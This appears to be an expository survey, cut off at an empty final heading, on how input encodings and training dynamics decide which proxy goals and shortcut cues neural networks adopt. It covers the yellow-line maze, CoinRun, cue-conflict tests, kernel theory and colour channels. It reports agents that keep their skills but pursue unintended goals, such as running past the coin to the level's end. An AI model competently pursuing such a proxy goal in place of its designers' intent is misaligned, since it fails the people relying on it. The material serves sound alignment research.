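# How input encoding choices steer which proxy goals a model adopts

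## What input encodings and proxy goals are

An input encoding is the rule that turns a situation into the numbers or tokens a machine-learning model receives. A proxy goal is a target the designer did not intend. Pursuing it earns the model the same success in training as pursuing the intended target, and the model still pursues it when the two no longer coincide. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a maze experiment that involves both encodings and proxy goals. An agent learned through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network until its actions collect more reward. It received reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. In later mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line instead, it usually went to the gem.

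Training did not penalise that choice, because the rewarded object was always a yellow line. An agent that headed for yellow things would have scored the same as one that headed for lines. If the designer wanted lines, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Why it settled on colour is harder to explain, but part of the reason may be how colour and shape were encoded in the network's input.

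### What a model receives

An image usually arrives as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) explain this encoding in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, their re-examination of the maze. A pure red pixel is 255 in the red grid and 0 in the other two. Colour is therefore given directly in the input, while a shape is a relation among many numbers, which the network must learn to compute.

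Robots often work from a much shorter list of inputs. Gymnasium, a library of simulated training tasks maintained by the Farama Foundation, includes a two-jointed arm whose controller gets ten numbers: the cosine and sine of each joint angle, the speeds of the two joints, the coordinates of a target, and the vector between the target and the arm's tip. Whoever chose these inputs could have left out the last vector without removing any information, because it can be calculated from the joint angles and the target's coordinates with school trigonometry. Including it saves the controller that calculation.

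A language model receives a sentence as tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, each identified by a number. "Unlockable" might arrive as three numbers, for "un", "lock" and "able". The numbers contain no information about spelling.

### Re-encoding, removal and addition

Designers can re-encode, remove or add information, and these changes have quite different consequences. Re-encoding keeps all the information but changes its form, such as by swapping the red and green grids in every image or replacing each digit in a text with its own arbitrary symbol. Removal discards information, as when colour images are converted to greyscale. Gymnasium's simulated humanoid is a small example of removal. According to the Farama Foundation, its observation leaves out the torso's horizontal coordinates by default and has 376 numbers; a setting restores the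 coordinates, bringing the total to 378. Turning that setting on is an addition, as is including a marker that identifies a passage's author to a language model.

Information theory gives the distinction a firm footing. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much one variable reveals about another. For any fixed function T,

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;T(Y)),

so processing Y can never make it more informative about X. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, a one-to-one renaming of the values leaves the quantity unchanged, while merging or eliminating values cannot raise it.

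By that measure a re-encoding should make no difference at all. It does make one, because learners have limited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text, so the two versions hold the same Shannon information about, for instance, the topic of the message. Any real reader or program will find the topic far more easily in the plain text. Their replacement measure fixes a family V of models that the learner can use:

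I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y|X) is the smallest average penalty that any model in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the smallest it can reach without X. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. If V contains every possible model, the formula reduces to Shannon's mutual information. When V is smaller, decrypting a message can increase the usable information in it.

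Re-encoding an input, removing information from it and adding information to it support different conclusions. If re-encoding changes which property of the input a model follows, the form of the information must have made the difference, because the information itself stayed the same. If performance collapses after information is removed, the model was depending on that information. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle colour differences, even though rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and they no longer seemed able to tell the colours apart once the experimenters controlled for odour. Removing the odour identified what the rats had used, but it couldn't have shown whether presenting the colours differently would have led them to use their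 eyes. If adding information improves performance, this suggests that the old input lacked something the task required, in which case the earlier failure is weak evidence about how the model learns.

Changing an encoding often preserves some information and loses the rest. For example, replacing a joint angle with its cosine and sine preserves the direction the arm points but loses the number of full turns it has made.

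### Cues, shortcuts and underspecification

A cue is any property of the input that a model could use to decide what to do. Several cues often point to the same answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues made a toy dataset of stars and moons, in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made the same way. The simple network they trained learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the object.

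That network had learned a shortcut, meaning it relied on a cue that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. The same paper describes image classifiers that recognize cows well on grass but poorly on a beach.

The star-and-moon task is also a case of underspecification, meaning that the training data fit several rules equally well and something else settles which rule the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, separate this from cases where the misleading cue really does predict better in training. Their example of the latter is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect knowledge that the photograph does not contain, so the best possible predictor on those data would have to use them. No such pressure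 exists when shape and location predict equally well. (The two situations can blur: *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that a cue's availability, or how easily a network can extract it, can outweigh its predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer.)

Underspecification complicates experiments on encoding. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on tests built to probe particular weaknesses. Comparing one training run before a change of encoding with one after it therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of the change.

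### The cue-conflict test

Researchers learn which cue a trained model follows by testing it on inputs where the cues conflict. The maze with the yellow gem and the red line was one such cue-conflict test. Colour and shape had agreed throughout training, but in this maze they pointed to different objects.

The best-known example comes from image classification. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose the texture 77.9% of the time. After training on photographs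 repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects, the same architecture chose the shape in 81% of such answers, so the preference for texture was not built into the architecture.

These percentages are easy to misinterpret. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score is a ratio, so a model that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The blended pictures also favour one cue or the other by accident, as in a keyboard covered in elephant skin whose outline is barely visible.

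Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28% when local shape was scrambled, where people kept 76%. This suggests that the network relied mostly on local shape, and that it followed texture in the conflict test partly because the blending had spread texture across the whole picture, including the background. A model can follow a conspicuous cue in a conflict without depending on it in ordinary images. Suppression is therefore the better test of dependence, but the conflict test more directly shows what a model will do when two cues disagree, which is when a proxy goal becomes visible.

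### Failures of capability and failures of goal

An agent in unfamiliar surroundings can fail by losing its skills or by using them for the wrong goal. The two failures look different in CoinRun, a simple video game where the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents mostly kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, dodging the enemies and running past the coin to the right-hand end. Agents that had lost their skills would have died or got stuck.

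Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and also tested the agent with the coin made invisible. It collected nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents were slightly drawn to the coin, since they missed it a little less often than an agent indifferent to it would have. Both teams could correct the behaviour with more varied training. In the original study, placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem.

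This pattern, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training, is called goal misgeneralization. It can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was in CoinRun, whereas in goal misspecification the feedback itself is faulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct.

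Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent, one of them by changing its input encoding. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers paired it with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and accumulated penalties. When they instead flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The flip preserved every pixel and changed only the encoding, but the agent could no longer navigate competently because it had never trained with flipped input. An experiment on proxy goals therefore has to use the new encoding during training as well, or at least confirm that the agent can still navigate.

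### When following a cue counts as having a goal

Shah and colleagues use a deliberately weak definition, in which a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well in a given setting without further tuning. The model need not represent the goal or desire it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model's behaviour in a new setting fits some other task instead of the intended one, even though the model could do the intended task there with a little tuning.

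Langosco and colleagues offer a probabilistic test for whether an agent's goal has misgeneralized. The test compares two average probabilities of the path τ that the agent followed. The first, p_agt(τ), averages over the many rewards an agent might be pursuing. The second, p_dev(τ), averages over "devices", fixed policies that pursue nothing. The goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the path when it led to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 when a policy got stuck after a change of starting point. They concede that the sums become intractable in large environments and that nobody has a good way to choose the weights in the averages.

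Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. A mouse in a maze, for example, might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, an agent that goes to the yellow gem might be pursuing yellow things, bright things, or high values in one of the three colour grids, and only further tests could tell these apart. A network may also lack a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent trained with cheese always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes heads for the corner and sometimes for the cheese.

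Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that it is useful to describe agents as having goals. They trained 108 agents to reach one or two particular objects in mazes, then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, many of them new to it. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, though nothing in training had required such consistency. This doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because Rajcic and Søgaard can reply that a good prediction shows only that the model of the agent fits, but a good fit is enough for studying encodings.

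A classifier that relies on texture has a shortcut, while an agent that navigates competently to the wrong object has a proxy goal. (Shah and colleagues apply the word "goal" to classifiers too, so a skin-lesion classifier misled by rulers in the photographs has the goal of detecting rulers.) Much of the evidence about encoding concerns classifiers, and applying it to agents requires three assumptions. First, the agent must recognize its target through the same sort of learned perception, so that a cue that is easy for a classifier to extract is also easy for the agent. Second, reward must shape that perception roughly as labels do, even though rewards are often sparse and the agent's own movements determine which images it trains on. Third, the agent's other skills must still work when the cue misleads it, because otherwise it is just failing to navigate, not pursuing a proxy goal.

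The evidence for the assumption about perception is mixed. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to outweigh colour, which agrees with some earlier work on convolutional classifiers, but the agent in the yellow-line maze relied on colour. If the ranking of two cues can reverse between mazes, a ranking found in photographs is a weak guide to what an agent will pursue. The more general finding that a cue's form affects whether a network uses it is more likely to carry over to agents.

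Encoding also affects some proxy goals more than others. In the yellow-line maze, the ambiguity was in the observations, because two visible properties marked the target and the agent followed one. In CoinRun, much of it was in the actions, since an agent can follow the rule "keep moving right" while paying little attention to the coin. Langosco and colleagues showed this by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. Their training method produces two outputs, a choice of action and an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. The estimate peaked when the agent stood at the wall, so it depended on something visible. But the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 trials where it got that far. Changing how the wall looks might well alter the estimate, but it is harder to see how that would stop the agent.

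## Why the form of a cue affects whether a network learns it

The agent in the yellow-line maze had two cues, colour and shape, that agreed throughout training. Even a model with two inputs and no hidden layers can show how the size of the numbers that encode each cue can determine which one a learner follows.

### A two-cue example

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model receive the inputs (a·y, b·y), where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the encoding. Either input alone gives away the label. The model multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so its output is (a·w₁ + b·w₂)·y. Because y² = 1, the squared error is the same on every example:

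(a·w₁ + b·w₂ − 1)²

Any weights with a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1 bring this to zero. If a = 2 and b = 1, then (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.2) all work, and nothing in the data favours one over another. The training method has to settle it. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which here is always a multiple of (a, b). Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line through (a, b) and stop where the error reaches zero:

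w = (a, b) / (a² + b²)

The first cue supplies a·w₁ = a²/(a² + b²) of the output. The scale is squared because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that weight. With a = 2 and b = 1, the weights are 0.4 and 0.2, so the cues supply 0.8 and 0.2 of the output. If the first cue points to +1 in a later test and the second points to −1, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model follows the first cue.

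Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that when many settings of a linear model's weights fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on squared error ends at the one closest to the starting weights, whatever the step size. Each step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions the inputs span.

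Halving the first input makes both cues size 1. Their shares are then equal, and the output is zero when the cues conflict. (In a real network, the random starting weights would break the tie.) Changing a cue's units also rescales it. If two equally large cues are lengths in metres, converting one to centimetres raises its share from 0.5 to 0.9999. Dividing the colour channels of an image by their standard deviations, a routine step in image processing, rescales them in the same way.

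Copying a cue into k identical inputs has the same effect as multiplying a single input by √k. If a competing cue arrives in one input of the same size, all k + 1 weights end at 1/(k + 1), so the copied cue supplies k/(k + 1) of the output, which is 0.75 for three copies and 0.99 for 99. Images contain a lot of copying, since the colour of a background may appear in thousands of pixels.

### When scale stops mattering

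The example depends on both cues matching the label in every training example. If the first cue instead matches in only 90% of them, while the second always does, the squared error is zero only when the first cue's weight is 0 and the second's is 1/b. Changing a doesn't affect this solution, and changing b changes the second weight but not the output. Any other invertible linear change of the inputs also leaves the learned output unchanged, because every linear function of the old inputs is also a linear function of the new ones. If only one such function minimizes the training error, gradient descent will reach it in either encoding.

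It may take far longer in one of them, though. According to Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the part of the error that lies along the i-th direction in the data shrinks in proportion to

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and the eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the inputs vary along that direction. With a = 10 and b = 1, the 90% example has eigenvalues of about 100.6 and 0.36, so the model learns one direction roughly 280 times faster than the other. If training stops when it has learned only the fast one, the unreliable cue contributes 0.80 to the output and the reliable cue 0.006. With a = b = 1 the ratio falls to 9, and a model stopped at the same stage relies on both cues equally. Both encodings lead to the same function in the end, but training often stops before the end.

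The loss function also matters. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in correct answers. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a linear model 300 inputs. One was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and whose values were multiplied by 10. Another always equalled the label, and the remaining 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the poor result was not due to stopping training too early.

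Many sets of weights can separate the two classes perfectly, even when there are more examples than weights. Gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, where the margin is the label times the output. A small weight on the amplified shortcut is enough for most examples, and weights on the noise inputs can correct the hundred or so exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that with enough amplification the shortcut contributes more to the output than the perfect cue does. They also prove that when there are more examples than inputs, the model can give every example the same margin only by relying on the perfect cue alone. Squared error on labels of ±1 is lowest when every margin equals 1, which is why it picked out the reliable cue in the 90% example.

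### Predictivity against availability

Real cues are rarely equally predictive, so it is useful to know how much availability can make up for lower predictivity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al.) uses artificial datasets in which the two can be set separately. Each example starts with two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut cue and z_c for the core cue, which is at least as predictive. Within a class, each number follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean y·μ, where y is the label, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6. A cue's predictivity ρ is the probability that the sign of its number matches the label, so a μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

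The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives 100 inputs,

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the cue's amplification, and it covers both of the changes in the two-cue example, since copying a cue and multiplying it both increase α. A second way to change availability is nesting, which passes a cue through a random network of one or more layers before it enters the sum. The cue is still recoverable, but the learner has to undo more layers to get it back.

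Measuring the effect takes some care, because even an ideal classifier would make some use of both cues when they are correlated. The researchers tested each model on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, many of them conflicts, and calculated

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of test points and ŷ is the model's decision. With decisions coded as 0 and 1, a model that uses only the shortcut scores 1 and a model that uses only the core cue scores −1. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

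The standard network had eight layers of 128 units with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. It trained on 3,200 examples, and the results are averages over ten runs. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. One network plotted in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

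When the shortcut had 64 times the amplification of the core cue, and a predictivity of 0.85 against the core cue's 0.9, the bias towards the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers. In another test, they matched the predictivities at 0.9, set the amplification ratio to 32 and varied only the activation function. Networks with ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, were more biased than linear ones, and a single hidden layer of either was enough to produce a bias. At equal amplification, networks favoured the less deeply nested cue, as expected.

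By the √k rule, a cue that fills a 64-by-64 patch of an image gets a ratio of 64 over a rival that occupies a single pixel. Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of size directly with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Each picture contained a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two cues. The researchers enlarged the circle from 400 pixels to as much as five times that area. When the cues were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle rose with its size. At four times the original area, the bias towards the circle remained even when it was the less predictive of the two.

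Similar effects appear in Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds dropped much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, masking parts of the background or turning it grey all made the networks rely more on the bird. These changes also remove information about the background, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of form than the vector experiments, where amplification leaves the information intact.

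### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks, to explain why a nonlinear network would be more sensitive to amplification than a linear one. In a very wide network, each weight barely changes during training, so the output is close to a linear function of the weights. A kernel k(x, x′) can then describe training by giving how much a training step on example x′ changes the output at x.

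A kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that it reproduces up to a constant factor, the eigenvalue. The trained network computes a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues. To simplify the algebra, the researchers shrank each class to a tight cluster around its centre. The centre of the positive class is Aμ, with coordinates a₁μ₁ and a₂μ₂, which are each cue's amplification times its μ.

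The kernel of a linear network is the ordinary dot product, which has just one such eigenfunction, ⟨Aμ, x⟩/‖Aμ‖². A close approximation to the kernel of a network with one hidden ReLU layer has two. One is the same linear function, and the other depends on the length of x and the squared cosine of the angle between x and Aμ.

Suppose the amplification of one cue now changes slightly. In the linear case, only the size of the learned function can change, because there is only one ingredient. In the ReLU case the proportions of the two ingredients change, and with them the shape of the function. The researchers measured the overlap between the old and new functions after scaling both to the same size, then took derivatives of the overlap with respect to each cue's amplification. For the linear network, all the derivatives are zero. For the ReLU network, the two cues' sensitivities ζ₁ and ζ₂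 first differ at the ninth derivative:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = (5670/‖Aμ‖¹⁸) · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplification and μ. If the cues are equally predictive, this is the more amplified cue. If their predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9, the network becomes more sensitive to the weaker predictor once that cue's amplification is about 1.2 times the other's.

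The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. A difference that first appears in the ninth derivative could be very small, and the formula doesn't predict the 0.53 in the experiment. The approximations seem harmless, because a simulation with the exact ReLU kernel and 50 training examples showed the same pattern.

### Are linear models biased or not?

The finding that linear models are nearly unbiased is consistent with the two-cue example, where a linear model gave one cue four times the share of the other. Hermann and colleagues derive the linear predictor ½⟨Aμ, x⟩/‖Aμ‖². For μ₁ = μ₂ = 1, its weights are (a, b)/(a² + b²), apart from a factor of ½ that comes from using 0 and 1 as labels, so the amplified cue supplies more of the output in their analysis too. They call the linear network unbiased because further amplification does not change the shape of its function, not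 because the cues contribute equally.

The experiments also differ from the two-cue example in that their two cues varied separately within each class, so thousands of examples determined one best linear function. The two-cue example had no single best function because its cues never varied separately. In the experiments, a linear network that trains for long enough gets close to the best function at any amplification, and the bias score compares the network with a classifier of the same linear form.

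Lim and colleagues use the same kernel theory and conclude that linear networks do favour shortcuts. In their account the cause is an imbalance in the data. Most training examples fall into large clusters that share the shortcut cue, while a few exceptions form small clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight that a linear network ends up giving to the direction of cluster k has the size

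π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k is its centre and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Take four clusters whose centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, two with 45% of the data each and two with 5%. If σ² is 0.25, the large clusters get weights of 0.64 and the small ones 0.17. If σ² is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance nearly disappears. This is why the earlier theory missed the effect: it assumed tight clusters.

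The two papers disagree less than it seems, because these weights belong to the best linear fit to the data. A measure that subtracts the reliance of an optimal classifier would probably count little of this as bias. The reliance is still a problem for a designer who wants the model to follow the core cue in new conditions, but the result suggests that rebalancing the data would help more than rescaling the inputs in such cases. Equal margins are also a more limited remedy than Puli and colleagues' example implies, since the perfect cue in that example contained no noise. Lim and colleagues show that with noisy clusters, a strong penalty on large outputs only brings the classifier closer to the squared-error solution, which still leans towards the large clusters.

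In their account, the form of a cue still matters because a longer centre vector ‖μ_k‖ makes the cue faster to learn. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the shortcut was a patch in the corner. Enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels increased the shortcut's availability, which they measured as the match between its labels and the kernel's leading eigenfunctions.

### Gradient starvation

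Cues also compete during training. In the two-cue example, the second weight stops growing at 0.2 because by then the first cue has removed most of the error. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and named this kind of effect gradient starvation.

With cross-entropy, an example with margin m pushes on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ). The push is 0.5 when the margin is 0 but only 0.007 when the margin is 5. Once an easy cue has given most examples a large margin, there is little gradient left from which to learn a harder one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define the effect exactly. Let s₁ be the strength of one cue and z₂* the trained network's response to another. The first cue starves the second if

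dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if making the first stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified wide network when two cues overlap in the training examples and the first is the stronger. (Strength here combines predictivity and availability, as Hermann and colleagues point out.)

A slight change in the data can make a network ignore a cue it would otherwise learn. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training longer or changing the optimizer, architecture or coordinate system did not restore the curved boundary. Since changing the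 coordinate system re-encodes the input, this result shows that re-encoding does not always make a network learn a cue it has ignored.

In their best-known test, a network had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. The digits were coloured, and colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test, while training on grey versions of the images gave 73.0%. This case is less clean than the points in the plane because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could be right at most 75% of the time and colour was the better predictor in training.

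A more revealing result came from adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps margins small so that the gradient does not run out. Accuracy rose to 68.4% with the colour still in place. On blank images that showed only the misleading colour, the penalised network scored 9.4%, exactly as the ordinary one did, so it had learned colour too. The difference was that it had also learned shape well enough to overrule it. (The researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions, which a designer could not normally do.)

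### The same scale under different optimizers

The shares in the two-cue example assume plain gradient descent. The optimizer Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. In the example, this cancels the effect of the difference between a and b on the step size, so both weights grow at the same rate and the first cue's share is a/(a + b). With a = 2 and b = 1, that share is 0.67 instead of 0.8, so the larger scale still gives an advantage, but a smaller one. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a similar tendency in real networks. On digits with a coloured patch as a shortcut, Adam generalized better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard version that uses random batches of examples, when the patch's correlation with the label flipped.

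Adam and other newer optimizers aren't safer in general, because which optimizer does better can depend on how strong a cue is. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that gave away the label, and later tested the networks on digits without it. They compared SGD with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of its updates across directions. SGD was more accurate on the plain digits when the added pixel had been faint, and Muon was more accurate when it had been bright. They attribute this to SGD learning the strongest cue first, which helps as long as that cue is the digit, while Muon learns all the cues at about the same rate.

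Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that networks learned the colour of digits early in training and their shape later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the bias towards colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Using smaller batches weakened the bias.

### Simplicity depends on the language

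A common explanation for shortcuts is that networks learn the simplest rule that fits the data. Whether a rule is simple depends on how the input is written. In binary, a number is even if its last digit is 0, but checking whether it is a multiple of three requires all the digits. In base three, the last digit shows whether the number is a multiple of three, while evenness depends on the sum of all the digits. Changing the base therefore changes which rule is simpler, even though the numbers stay the same.

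The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. K_U(r) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in language U that computes the rule r. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every rule r,

K_U(r) ≤ K_V(r) + c

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest V program for r gives a U program for r. The interpreter's length is c, which does not depend on r.

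A fixed constant hardly matters for very long programs, but the rules that compete as proxy goals, such as "go to yellow things" and "go to lines", may be quite short. Suppose rule A is g bits shorter than rule B in language V. The theorem, applied in both directions, guarantees that A is also shorter in U only if g is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters, and an interpreter can easily run to hundreds or thousands of bits. If the two rules take 40 and 60 bits in V, the gap of 20 is far too small to guarantee the order in U, which may well be reversed.

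The input encoding affects how easily a network can detect a cue. Red, green and blue values make yellow easier to detect than a diagonal line. If the network instead received a list of objects with a field for shape, it could find the line with one comparison.

The theorem cannot predict what networks will learn, because they do not search for the shortest program. But gradient descent from zero favors solutions with short weight vectors, and the encoding affects how long those vectors are. In the two-cue example, a rule that uses only the first cue needs a weight of 1/a, so the squared length of its weight vector is 1/a². When a = 2, this is 0.25, compared with 1 for a rule that uses only the second cue. When a = 0.5, it is 4, so the second cue is simpler by this measure.

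## Colour channels in maze-solving agents

The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line received its images as separate grids for red, green and blue. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow object has high values in both the red and green grids, and an agent can find it through either one.

### The yellow-line maze

Langosco and colleagues based the experiment on Maze, a game from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In the original, a mouse looks for cheese. They replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line, put it in a random place in each level and gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching it. The mazes had between 3×3 and 25×25 squares, and the background texture varied. Because the line could be anywhere, the agent could not succeed by learning a location, the way the CoinRun agent had.

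The agent trained for 200 million steps before being tested with the yellow gem and the red line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. In 102 trials, not counting those where the only route to the gem crossed the line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

One explanation is that colour is directly present in the input, while the network has to compute shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek set out to test this explanation and first found a flaw in the set-up that has little to do with colour. The game draws each level at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent, which leaves each square of a 25×25 maze two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The remaining objects were only one to four coloured pixels, which makes their shape hard to recognize.

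The flaw makes the 89% less impressive, though it probably doesn't account for all of it. If the two objects disappear independently at those rates, an agent with no preference that went to whichever object was visible, and chose at random when both or neither were, would reach the gem first in 65% of levels. The line must often have been invisible in training too, so the trained agent may also have learned a way to search for it, such as following the left-hand wall.

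### Red, green and blue lines

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze that always had 5×5 squares and no dead ends, so the agent could reach either object without crossing the other. The original gem had been a slightly different yellow from the line, and the red line had contained a few yellow pixels, so they redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, with every channel at either 0 or 255. A training run now took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

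They then trained 100 agents with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a yellow line crossed an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

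Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several navigated well and showed no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, the agents went for the gem, and some navigated badly.

If the agents had simply learned to value colour over shape, changing a red line to a green one should have made no difference, since neither is yellow. The channels suggest a better explanation. On a black background, each object looks like this in the two channels that make up yellow:

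| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that uses only the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to choose by colour. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in that channel, so the agent can only distinguish them by shape. If it has learned anything about shape, it goes to the line and appears to choose by shape. An agent that uses only the red channel shows the opposite pattern.

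Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the results for red and green lines differed because the colours of the background textures were unevenly spread over the channels. They trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, although more of those agents lost competence. When the agents trained on black had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

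### How the seed breaks the tie

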